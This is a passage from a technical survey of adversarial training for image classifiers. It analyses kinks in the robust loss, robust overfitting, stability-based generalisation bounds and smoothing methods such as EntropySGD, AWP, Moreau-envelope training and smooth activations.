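Their own model shows how wide the gap can get. With ε = 0.1, w = 14.1 and u close to zero, the error (|u| + 0.1)w is above 1, so the robust loss is (|u| + 0.1)w − 1/2, which is linear in u on each side of zero. The fixed-example sharpness is 1, whereas the sharpness at u = 0 would be about 200 without the adversary. Yet the slope of the robust loss in u jumps from −14.1 to 14.1 at zero, and gradient descent keeps crossing that point. The attack has replaced a region of high curvature with a kink, which cannot be detected by measuring second derivatives on either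 side of it.

The robust loss keeps oscillating even when the measured sharpness is far below 2/α, possibly because the adversarial examples change between steps. A gradient step should lower the loss on the current examples if the sharpness stays low along the step, but the next attack can still find examples with a higher loss.

A test for kinks that takes less computation is to rerun the attack at θ and θ + hv and divide the change in the parameter gradient by h. As h shrinks, this ratio levels off for a smooth loss but grows like 1/h at a kink. Liu and colleagues' similarity test also reruns the attack, but it compares perturbations instead of gradients. Random starts would add noise to either test if the attack is inexact.

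### Flatness as a predictor of robustness

Sharpness describes how the loss responds to changes in the parameters, whereas robustness concerns changes in the input. The two are related in a linear model because a change in the input has the same effect on the score as some change in the weights. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied the relationship in deep networks by perturbing the weights and measuring the change in robust loss. Other researchers have since designed training methods to find flat minima.

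Walter and colleagues work out the link for the last layer. A change in the features φ has the same effect on the scores as a suitable change in the weights W that multiply them. They therefore use a measure called relative sharpness,

$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|\phi\|_2^2\,\Big(1-\sum_j p_j^2\Big),$$

and bound the rise in the loss by a term proportional to κ times the squared length of the input perturbation, plus a cubic term.

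To test this, they took ordinarily trained networks and multiplied W by factors from 0.25 to 50. On small $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 0.025, larger factors made the loss rise much less, almost to zero at the top of the range. The catch is that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest. The networks make the same mistakes on the same perturbed images, whatever their sharpness. Two classes are enough to see this:

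| Lead of the correct class, original network | Loss, original | Loss, W multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (clean image) | 0.127 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.5 (small perturbation) | 0.474 | 0.007 |
| −0.5 (larger perturbation) | 0.974 | 5.007 |

The scaled network's loss has a flat basin around the clean image and rises steeply near the decision boundary. Walter and colleagues observed such basins in their networks, with widths that varied from image to image.

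They also measured relative sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255. It peaked at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept increasing, because the attack had reached a region where the network was confidently wrong. Flatness at an input is therefore a sign that the network is confident there, whether or not its prediction is correct.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that their bound also has an error. It has no term proportional to the length of the perturbation, on the grounds that the gradient is zero at a minimum. But at a minimum of the average loss, the examples' gradients cancel and need not each be zero. Suppose the training set has three examples with input 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and no example has a zero gradient. Moving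 the input of a correctly classified example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the bound allows.

Opazo's replacement restores the missing term. If d is the change in the features, g the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and D the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes, the loss rises by at most

$$\|d\|_2\,\|g\|_2+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|_2^2.$$

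Opazo tested five trained CIFAR-10 ResNets on 2,048 test images, moving the features by up to 0.3% of their length in the direction of g. The loss always rose by more than the old quadratic term. At 0.1%, the missing linear term was typically about ten times as large as the quadratic one, so the slope of the loss matters far more than its curvature for small perturbations.

Relative sharpness also depends on how the network is parameterized. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes ‖W‖ and hence κ. Opazo used such a shift to multiply the quadratic term by 100 while changing the probabilities by less than one part in a trillion. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles κ on average, compared with mean-centred weights.

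## Non-smoothness and robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a low robust loss on the training images often doesn't carry over to new images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, cutting the step size after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under 10-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. It was surprising in 2020 because ordinary networks seldom get worse on test data however long they train.

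Unlike the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, robust overfitting is gradual, happens with multi-step attacks, and lowers the network's accuracy on test images even under the attack used in training.

| Perturbation set | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
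| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

(Rice and colleagues give the last radius as 76/255 in their table and 128/255 in their text.)

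The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using 1,000 held-out training images, since choosing it on the test set would leak information. A ResNet-18 stopped this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The usual remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Penalties on the weights gave at most 47.0%, while cutout and mixup, which alter the training images, gave 51.2% and 50.9%.

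Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress of the preceding years. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances clean and robust errors, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using its best checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues also used the best checkpoint from plain PGD training, it reached 57.7% with the same architecture and test attack. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%.

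### Replacing one training example

One line of theory attributes robust overfitting to the non-smoothness of the robust loss. It relies on uniform stability. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant ρ if replacing any one example in any training set of N examples changes the trained model's expected loss on every test example by at most ρ.

The expected gap between test loss and training loss is then at most ρ. This follows from comparing two models, one trained on the original training set and one trained on the same set with a fresh example z′ swapped in for some other example. The first model's loss on z′ is a test loss, and the second model's is a training loss. Because the two training sets differ in one example, these losses differ by at most ρ on average.

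Now run stochastic gradient descent on both sets, drawing one example per step and using the same random draws. Let $D_t$ be the distance between the two parameter vectors after t steps. With probability 1/N, a draw picks the example that differs. Neither gradient is longer than $L_\theta$, so this step adds at most $2\alpha L_\theta$ to the distance. Otherwise both runs take a step on the same loss. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are its gradients at the two parameter vectors,

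$$D_{t+1}^2=D_t^2-2\alpha(g_1-g_2)\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_2)+\alpha^2\|g_1-g_2\|^2.$$

For a convex loss with smoothness constant L, the product $(g_1-g_2)\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_2)$ is at least $\|g_1-g_2\|^2/L$. If α is at most 2/L, the second term therefore cancels the third, and a shared example never pushes the runs apart. Only the example that differs can do that, so

$$\mathbb E[D_T]\le\frac{2\alpha L_\theta T}{N},\qquad\text{and the gap is at most}\quad\frac{2\alpha L_\theta^2T}{N}.$$

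Hardt, Recht and Singer proved this in 2016. More data shrinks the bound in proportion.

A kink breaks the argument. On the loss |θ| with a step size of 0.1, two runs at 0.03 and −0.03 move to −0.07 and 0.07, so the distance between them grows from 0.06 to 0.14 although they share the loss. Convexity alone guarantees only that the product above isn't negative. The squared distance can then grow by $4\alpha^2L_\theta^2$ at every step, and after T steps the distance can reach

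$$2\alpha L_\theta\sqrt T$$

even if the runs never draw the example that differs. Bassily and colleagues showed in 2020 that a term of this order is unavoidable for non-smooth convex losses in general. With $L_\theta=1$, α = 0.01, T = 10,000 and N = 50,000, the bound for smooth losses is 0.004, while the extra term is 2 and stays at 2 however much data we add.

### A bound without the radius

*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) applies the non-smooth bound to the robust loss and shows that an adversary can cause the bad case even when the clean loss is smooth. In the construction, one of the two runs stays at θ = 0. In the other, the training example that differs between the runs pushes many weights slightly past a kink, and the attack on each later example then makes the update move a different weight. T steps of length α in perpendicular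 directions add up to a distance of about $\alpha\sqrt T$, which matches the upper bound in its dependence on α and T.

In principle, a tiny step size solves the problem. With $T = N^2$ steps of size $N^{-3/2}$, both the optimisation error and the instability shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. Xing and colleagues call this choice impractical. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it would take 2.5 billion steps of size about $9 \times 10^{-8}$.

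Xing and colleagues also argue that $\ell_\infty$ training is less stable than $\ell_2$ training, based on linear regression, where the $\ell_\infty$ loss has many more kinks. The evidence from networks is mixed. Rice and colleagues measured larger drops under $\ell_\infty$ on three of their four datasets. On ImageNet the $\ell_2$ drop was larger, but the final $\ell_\infty$ accuracy varied by about nine points over the last five epochs. In Xing and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs without data augmentation, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was 41.7 points for $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 and 38.5 for $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255. The $\ell_\infty$ network had also fitted its training images less well (75.5% against 97.2%), which limits how large its gap can be. I wouldn't read much into either comparison, since the radii are chosen by convention and the two balls differ in difficulty.

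### A bound with the radius, and when to stop

Xiao and colleagues, in their paper on stability, object that this bound is the same for every ε. As ε goes to zero, adversarial training turns into ordinary training, so its stability should too. They use the approximate smoothness of the robust loss, whose gradient can jump by at most $\eta=2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$. For a convex loss and α up to $1/L_{\theta\theta}$, a step on a shared example then pushes the two runs apart by at most αη. Adding up the steps gives

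$$\mathbb E[D_T]\le\Big(\eta+\frac{2L_\theta}{N}\Big)\alpha T,$$

which is the smooth bound again when ε = 0.

What matters in the end is the excess risk, the amount by which the robust test loss exceeds the best achievable. Let R be the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. With a fixed step size, Xiao and colleagues bound the excess risk by

$$L_\theta\eta\,\alpha T+\frac{2L_\theta^2\alpha T}{N}+\frac{R^2}{\alpha T}+L_\theta^2\alpha.$$

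The first two terms bound the generalisation gap and grow with training time. The last two bound the optimisation error, and the third shrinks with training time. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best time to stop,

$$T^*=\frac{R}{\alpha\sqrt{L_\theta\eta+2L_\theta^2/N}},$$

where the bound equals $2R\sqrt{L_\theta\eta+2L_\theta^2/N}+L_\theta^2\alpha$.

Suppose $L_\theta=L_{\theta x}=R=1$, α = 0.01 and N = 50,000. Without an adversary, the formula gives a stopping time of about 15,800 steps and an excess risk of at most 0.02. At $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, the stopping time falls to about 400 steps and the bound rises to 0.51. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how quickly the first term comes to dominate the bound as the radius grows.

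The new bound grows like $\eta T$ and the older one like $L_\theta\sqrt T$, so the older bound is tighter once $\eta\sqrt T$ exceeds $L_\theta$ (up to a constant factor). With the constants derived above, this happens after about 1,000 steps in the example. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for some approximately smooth losses, in which the $\eta$ term grows like $\eta\alpha\sqrt T$, so a gap of $\sqrt T$ remains between their upper and lower bounds.

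To match the theory, they trained ResNet-18s with a constant step size of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (in units of 1/255). Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. They describe the decline as close to linear in T at small radii and closer to $\sqrt T$ at large ones, and leave the reason open. A gap that followed the smaller of the two upper bounds would behave like this, since the bounds cross earlier when η is larger. But the evidence is the shapes of a few curves, with no repeat runs.

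The usual step-size schedule is harder to reconcile with the theory. When the step size varies, the bound on the gap depends on the sum of the step sizes. With 100 epochs at 0.1, 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001, about 95% of that sum accumulates before the first cut. Under the bound, the gap should therefore have almost stopped growing by epoch 100, which is just when robust overfitting starts. Rice and colleagues also tried smoother schedules, which gave smoother curves and a lower peak but still led to overfitting.

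The same analysis gives some support to weight averaging, where the final model is the average of the parameters over training. Each update affects only the parameters that come after it, which on average make up half of the run. With a convex loss, averaging over the whole run therefore halves the bound on the generalisation gap without changing the bound on the optimisation error.

Xiao and colleagues extend the bound to non-convex losses, using step sizes that shrink like 1/t. A term of $L_\theta\eta T/L_{\theta\theta}$ remains no matter how many examples there are. If the loss is strongly convex in θ, the bound stops growing with T, so there is no reason to stop early. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of probabilistic robustness, reuses the non-convex argument. Its single-step lemma uses η where αη would do, which makes the result looser than necessary.

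### How far an attack drives two models apart

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, point out a weakness in approximate smoothness. The value $\eta=2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ holds for any rule that picks a perturbation inside the ball, so the bound is the same for a strong attack, a weak attack and a rule that leaves the image unchanged. The bound also does not vanish as N grows.

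They measure the attack itself instead. Let q be the largest ratio between the distance separating an attack's perturbations for two models and the distance between the models' parameters, counting only models more than some small distance c apart. With distances in the input measured in the Euclidean norm, one step of training gives

$$\mathbb E[D_{t+1}]\le(1+\alpha L_{\theta\theta}+\alpha L_{\theta x}q)\,\mathbb E[D_t]+\frac{2\alpha L_\theta}{N}.$$

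Every contribution now has a factor of 1/N, because the runs start from the same point and only the example that differs can separate them. The attack only amplifies that separation. If q stays bounded for both the training and test attacks, the gap is of order 1/N.

However, at $\alpha=1/L_{\theta\theta}$ the distance can double at every step even when q = 0, so after 16 steps it can have grown by a factor of more than 50,000, the number of training images in CIFAR-10. The bound is therefore informative about the rate in N for a fixed, small number of steps, but not useful for a full run on CIFAR-10. Convexity removes the doubling but not the growth caused by q. The bound stops growing with T only if the loss is strongly convex and q is small.

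Sign-based PGD has no bounded q, because its steps jump whenever an entry of the input gradient changes sign. Two nearly identical models can therefore receive perturbations up to $2\epsilon\sqrt d$ apart. In this case, Tian and Mao's bound on the gap tends to a constant proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt d$ as N grows. They say that this doesn't prove that the gap stays positive.

That constant is mostly an artefact of the proof, which charges the test loss for the distance the perturbation moves. When an attack jumps between two equally bad perturbations, the loss doesn't change. The true robust loss has Lipschitz constant $L_\theta$ however far the worst perturbation jumps. So if the test attack always comes within τ of the true maximum, its losses on two models differ by at most

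$$L_\theta D_T+\tau,$$

and τ replaces the constant. What remains of the case against the sign function is its effect during training, through q in the growth factor.

Tian and Mao tested that effect by replacing sign(g) in the attack with tanh(γg), which is smooth and approaches the sign function as γ grows. They trained on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255. At γ = 100,000 the test error rose after epoch 100 as usual. At γ = 10 it did not rise, and the gap between training and test error was smaller. But the network trained at γ = 10 was vulnerable to sign-based PGD even on its training images.

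This makes the experiment hard to interpret. If an entry of the gradient is 0.001, tanh(10g) moves that pixel by 1% of a full step, so ten steps of 2/255 cover only 0.2/255. The smoother attack is therefore also much weaker, and Xiao and colleagues had already seen less overfitting at small radii. A second experiment has the same problem. Tian and Mao used the steepest-ascent direction for various p while still projecting onto the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Training with p = 1 generalised well, while nearly every p from 1.3 upwards left a generalisation gap of more than 30 percentage points. But the p = 1 direction changes only one colour value per step, so ten steps alter at most ten of the 3,072 values, each by no more than 8/255. Training on such small changes is close to ordinary training. Isolating the effect of the sign function would require comparing a smooth and a sign-based attack that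 reach the same loss.

### Averages, shallow networks and simultaneous updates

Uniform stability is defined by the worst possible pair of datasets. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) extends the approach of Xiao and colleagues to stability averaged over the data distribution. The analysis tracks the gradient norms along the training path, which depend on the initial robust loss and the noise in the gradients. A term proportional to $\eta L_\theta$ times the sum of the step sizes also appears here, and Tian and Mao note that the final bounds still don't vanish as N grows.

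Xing and colleagues prove a stability result for two-layer networks with either smooth activations or ReLU units. They train only the first layer, add random noise during training, and assume that the network is very wide and starts near zero, and that the targets are a linear function of the input plus noise. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model, so the linear analysis also applies to it. As in the convergence proofs for very wide networks, the parameters stay unrealistically close to their starting values.

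Free adversarial training, a faster alternative to PGD training, uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the parameters, instead of finishing the attack first. Farnia and Ozdaglar argued on theoretical grounds in 2021 that simultaneous updates generalise better in min-max problems, assuming a strongly concave inner problem. Xing and colleagues object that this work concerned generative adversarial networks, where two networks train against each other, and that adversarial training is a different problem.

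Their own bound, however, gets worse when the attack is less accurate. If the attack's perturbation can be a distance Δ from the exact one, the bound on $D_T$ gains a term of order $L_{\theta x}\Delta\,\alpha T$. Their $\ell_2$ experiments on CIFAR-10 compared one-step and five-step training at similar robust training accuracies of 70% to 80%, testing each network with the attack it had trained on. The gap between robust training and test accuracy was sometimes much larger with one step. This is evidence for using accurate attacks, but the comparison doesn't test simultaneous updates.

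### Kinks, scarce data or hard examples

The stability account has the right qualitative shape, with a gap that grows with the radius and with training time, but its constants are a weakness. For a deep network, nobody knows $L_\theta$ or $L_{\theta x}$, and over all parameters they are usually infinite. Even for the two-weight network $w_2w_1x$, the derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2x$, which grows without bound as $w_2$ grows. The bounds are meaningful only if training stays in a bounded region, and even then they may be far too large to predict anything. As Tian and Mao acknowledge, upper bounds also can't show that a model must generalise badly.

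There are simpler explanations for robust overfitting. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones, so robust overfitting might simply result from too little training data. In 2021 Chen Liu and co-authors attributed it to networks fitting hard training examples. An image might be hard because it is ambiguous or mislabelled, and a network that bends its decision boundary to fit every perturbation of such an image will tend to misclassify nearby images.

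Most of the experiments so far don't distinguish between these explanations. Raising the radius increases η, but it also makes more examples hard and probably increases the amount of data needed. Weakening the attack with tanh has the opposite effect on all three.

Experiments that add data are more informative. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier. With early stopping, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 53% to 59.8%. Without early stopping, robust accuracy at the end of training averaged 52.9%, varying widely between epochs but not declining severely. Scarce data explains this result well. If the η term in Xiao and colleagues' bound causes robust overfitting, the bound doesn't explain the result, because that term doesn't depend on N. In the worked example above, even unlimited data would move the best stopping time by less than one step.

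Scarce data alone doesn't explain the timing, however, and the hard-example account seems to me the most natural explanation for it. While the step size is large, the parameters bounce around too much to fit hard individual images. After the first step-size cut, the parameters can settle, and the network starts to fit the images it had been missing. To test this account against the stability bounds, one could train separately on equal numbers of easy and hard images, with the same radius, step sizes and number of steps. The bounds use worst-case constants, so they would be identical for both groups and couldn't explain any difference in overfitting.

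## Methods that make the robust loss smoother

If kinks in the robust loss slow training or hurt generalisation, removing them should help. For a smooth network, the parameter gradient can jump by at most $\eta=2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$. A method can reduce these jumps by lowering the radius $\epsilon$ or changing the network, or it can average them out by training on a blurred version of the loss. Most of the methods below raise robust accuracy, typically by one to three percentage points on CIFAR-10. Most also regularise the network, which makes it hard to tell whether the gains come from a smoother loss.

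### Raising the radius gradually

Liu and colleagues start training at radius zero and raise the radius as training goes on. In a training period of D epochs, their linear and cosine schedules set the radius at epoch d to

$$\epsilon_{\max}\frac dD\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}2\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big),$$

capped at the target radius. For CIFAR-10 the target is 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is 16/255, so both schedules reach the target halfway through the period. Since η is proportional to ε, the gradient jumps less early on, when the steps are largest. The final loss is no smoother than before.

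There is also a periodic version, which resets the perturbation radius and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150, saves the network at the end of each period, and combines the predictions of the three saved networks. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks. The ResNet-18 has half its usual width.

| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 | Clean, one network | Robust, one network | Clean, three networks | Robust, three networks |
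|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, constant radius | 81.4% | 42.7% | 79.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18, cosine | 81.6% | 43.8% | 80.1% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18, linear | 81.5% | 44.3% | 79.7% | 49.3% |
| VGG, constant radius | 71.8% | 41.4% | 71.7% | 43.4% |
| VGG, cosine | 74.9% | 41.1% | 76.1% | 44.2% |
| VGG, linear | 76.4% | 41.6% | 78.1% | 44.4% |

Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from combining three networks. On ResNet-18, the ensemble adds 6.3 points at a constant radius, while scheduling the radius adds 1.1 to 1.6 points to a single network and less than half a point to the ensemble. The ensemble needs no extra training time, but it triples the computation for each prediction. On VGG, scheduling barely changes the robustness of a single network but raises its clean accuracy by three to five points.

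Even the gain on a single ResNet-18 might come from reduced robust overfitting. These networks trained for all 200 epochs, long enough for robust overfitting to occur, but the scheduled ones spent only half of those epochs at the full radius. A constant-radius run with early stopping would be a fairer baseline.

The evidence that scheduling helps optimisation is better on MNIST, at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.4. The schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant radius did. With very narrow networks, training at a constant radius failed to converge, whereas both schedules gave competitive results. This fits the linear models for which a large radius makes θ = 0 the best choice, since a schedule lets a network that starts near zero learn first at a radius where the features are still useful. Warming up the learning rate over the first ten epochs did not have the same effect.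 It did worse at a low final learning rate and sometimes failed to converge at higher ones.

### Averaging the loss over nearby parameters

EntropySGD, which Chaudhari and colleagues designed for ordinary training, replaces the training loss F with

$$S(\theta)=-\log\int\exp\Big(-F(\theta')-\frac\gamma2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\Big)\,d\theta'.$$

This is a soft version of the Moreau envelope. It replaces the minimum with an integral over all nearby parameters, giving more weight to those with a low loss. The gradient of S is γ(θ − m), where m is the weighted average of θ′.

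Kanai and colleagues proved that if F is never negative, S has a Lipschitz gradient on any bounded region, even if F has kinks. The matrix of second derivatives of S is γI − γ²Σ, where Σ is the covariance of θ′. Since a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the second derivative of S in any direction is at most γ, and this bound is enough for the descent lemma. For example, if F is |θ| and γ = 1, F has a kink at zero, but S is smooth there, with a second derivative of about 0.53.

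The algorithm follows this objective only loosely. With γ = 0.03, as in the experiments, the distance penalty alone would let each parameter vary with a standard deviation of 5.8, far larger than a typical network weight. Training instead takes 20 or 30 short gradient steps from θ with very little noise, and moves θ towards a running average of the points visited. Over 20 steps of size 0.1 under a steady gradient, the penalty shortens the distance travelled by only about 3%. The method is therefore close to ordinary training with some averaging of the weights.

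Kanai and colleagues compared it with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a 2020 method by Wu and colleagues, in the same set-up. All networks were trained with ten-step PGD at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Robust accuracy | Plain | EntropySGD | AWP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.0% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack | 51.9% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
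| SVHN, ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | 53.1% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | 27.7% | 28.7% | 31.0% | 30.9% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are small but probably real, since the standard deviations are at most half a point. The team chose each network's stopping point by its robust accuracy on the test set, which inflates the results in all four columns. EntropySGD took about as long as ordinary adversarial training, whereas AWP adds about 8% to the training time.

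### Flat minima are not the same as a smooth loss

AWP adds a second adversary, who changes the weights. It minimises

$$\max_{v}F(\theta+v),$$

where the change v to each layer may be as long as a small fraction of that layer's weights, 0.5% or 1% in these experiments. A minimum scores well only if the robust loss stays low all around it, so the method favours flat minima.

AWP doesn't remove kinks, however, and it can create them, because taking a maximum over weights has the same effect as taking a maximum over inputs. In one dimension, with weight changes of length up to r, the loss |θ| becomes |θ| + r, which has the same kink. The smooth loss θ² becomes (|θ| + r)², whose slope jumps from −2r to 2r at zero. AWP still matches or beats EntropySGD in three of the four rows above and is only 0.1 points behind in the other, which suggests that a method can match these gains without making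 its training objective smoother.

### Adding noise

Xing and colleagues add Gaussian noise to both the weights and the image before each attack. They compute the perturbation and the parameter gradient at the noisy point, then apply that gradient to the original weights. In linear regression, the robust loss has kinks near θ = 0 and where the model fits an example exactly. The noise makes a gradient step unlikely to start close to these kinks.

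The earlier example of |θ| shows how this helps stability. A step of size 0.1 moved two runs at 0.03 and −0.03 from 0.06 apart to 0.14 apart. If we add the same random number, with standard deviation 0.1, to both parameters before computing the gradients, the two points land on opposite sides of the kink only 24% of the time. Otherwise both runs take the same step and stay 0.06 apart, so the average distance after the step is 0.079. More noise would reduce this average further, but it would also blur the loss that training minimises.

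For linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss with Gaussian inputs, Xing and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between two runs. It keeps the term that grows like $\alpha\sqrt T$ in the non-smooth bound, but multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the training set grows. The guarantee requires a small step size, and the largest step size allowed gets smaller as the noise shrinks. They also report that suitable noise improves generalisation in deep networks.

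### Training on the Moreau envelope

The method with the strongest guarantee uses the Moreau envelope itself. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, keep two copies of the parameters, w and u, and minimise

$$F(w)+\frac p2\|w-u\|^2$$

over both. At the minimum the two copies agree, so the best parameters are the same as for F. Each round takes many stochastic gradient steps on w with u held fixed, and then moves u part of the way towards w, so that u becomes τu + (1 − τ)w.

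The penalty makes w stable however many kinks F has. If p exceeds $L_{\theta\theta}$, the objective in w is strongly convex and has a single minimiser. Replacing one of the N training examples changes its gradient by at most $2L_\theta/N$, so the minimiser moves by at most

$$\frac{2L_\theta}{(p-L_{\theta\theta})N}.$$

The problem in u is smooth, since its objective is the envelope. With suitably shrinking steps for u, Xiao and colleagues bound the generalisation gap after T rounds by a term of order

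$$\frac{L_\theta^2\,T^{\,q}}{\min(L_{\theta\theta},\,p-L_{\theta\theta})\,N},\qquad q<1.$$

The term in η is gone, so for any fixed T the gap now approaches zero as the amount of data grows, as in ordinary training. According to the paper, this is the first uniformly stable algorithm for weakly convex, non-smooth losses.

The guarantee requires solving for w in each round to within a distance of order 1/N. Stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of N² steps to do this, or 2.5 billion on CIFAR-10. The practical version runs for one epoch per round, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

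The method still prevented robust test accuracy from falling late in training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The next table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 for a WideResNet-28-10.

| Training loss and data | Stochastic gradient descent | Moreau-envelope method |
|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | 50.80% | 51.66% |
| Robust loss, extra images | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% |
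| TRADES, extra images | 59.45% | 62.76% |

The gain is almost the same with and without the extra images. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that robust overfitting and scarce data are separate problems, and that the gains from addressing each add up.

In their own ablations, though, robust accuracy depended much more on the averaging than on the envelope. In the main experiments τ is (t − 1)/t in round t, so u is the plain average of the weights at the end of every epoch so far. Setting p = 0 removes the penalty and leaves only weight averaging, which has no such stability guarantee. Robust accuracy with the TRADES loss was 63.17% at p = 0 and stayed between 62.4% and 63.9% for values of p from 0.00001 to 100,000, with no trend. Reducing the averaging lowered accuracy from 63.17% at τ = 0.995 to 58.34% at τ = 0.5 and 56.86% at τ = 0.

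The results at large p are puzzling. With p = 100,000, even a gradient step of size 0.001 on the penalty would multiply the distance between w and u by 99, and training would diverge at once. The penalty in those runs probably didn't act as the formula describes.

### Smooth activations

Kinks in the robust loss of a ReLU network come from the maximum over perturbations and from the ReLU units. Replacing ReLU with a smooth unit removes the kinks from the units, so $D_{\theta\theta}$ and $D_{\theta x}$ disappear from the bound on the gradient's jump and only $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ remains. The robust loss also becomes weakly convex on any bounded region of parameters, which the guarantees for the Moreau envelope require.

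The choice of activation function affects the remaining constants. Softplus, log(1 + exp(kz))/k, approaches ReLU as k grows, but its second derivative at zero is k/4, so a close approximation is barely smoother than ReLU in practice. Swish has a second derivative of 1/2 at zero.

In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed replacing ReLU with smooth activation functions and called the method smooth adversarial training. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with swish in a ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy under PGD at $\ell_\infty$ radius 4/255 from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy by 0.9 points. This robustness gain is much larger than those in the tables above, and the replacement adds almost no computation.

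They also tested a network that computed its outputs with ReLU but used the slope of a smooth unit when computing gradients. Robust accuracy rose by a few points, although the loss had the same kinks as before. Part of the benefit therefore comes from more useful gradients, both for the attack and for the weight updates. Later in 2020, Gowal and colleagues found that swish did best on CIFAR-10 but that other smooth units did not reliably beat ReLU, so smoothness alone doesn't guarantee better robustness.

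### Flattening the loss in the input

Another group of methods makes the loss nearly linear around each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) penalise curvature by comparing the input gradient at an image with the input gradient a short distance h away, along a direction z based on the gradient's signs:

$$\|\nabla_xf(\theta;x+hz)-\nabla_xf(\theta;x)\|_2^2.$$

Qin and colleagues (2019) instead search the whole perturbation set for the largest departure from linearity,

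$$E(\theta;x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big|f(\theta;x+\delta)-f(\theta;x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_xf(\theta;x)\big|,$$

and penalise both E and the change that the linear approximation predicts at that δ.

RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 trained with the first method at 38.50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, well below the 48.0% that Kanai and colleagues got from plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18. It lists a WideResNet-40-8 trained with the second method at 52.84%, about one percentage point above their result for a similarly large network.

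Both methods minimise the clean loss plus penalties rather than the robust loss, so the smoothness constant of the robust loss does not limit their step size. Their success therefore does not contradict the argument of Kanai and colleagues that making the loss flatter in the input raises the robust loss's smoothness constant in θ.

The two results also fit together in another way. For any perturbation in the set,

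$$f(\theta;x+\delta)\le f(\theta;x)+\epsilon\|\nabla_xf(\theta;x)\|_q+E(\theta;x).$$

If E is zero, the robust loss is the sum of the first two terms. Under $\ell_\infty$ the second term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries, and it can have a kink wherever one of those entries changes sign, as in a linear model. Flattening the loss can therefore make the network more robust while leaving the kinks in place, because a nearly linear loss with a small input gradient cannot rise much within the ball. These methods improve robustness but don't guarantee that the robust loss becomes smoother in θ.

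### Softer targets for sparse attacks

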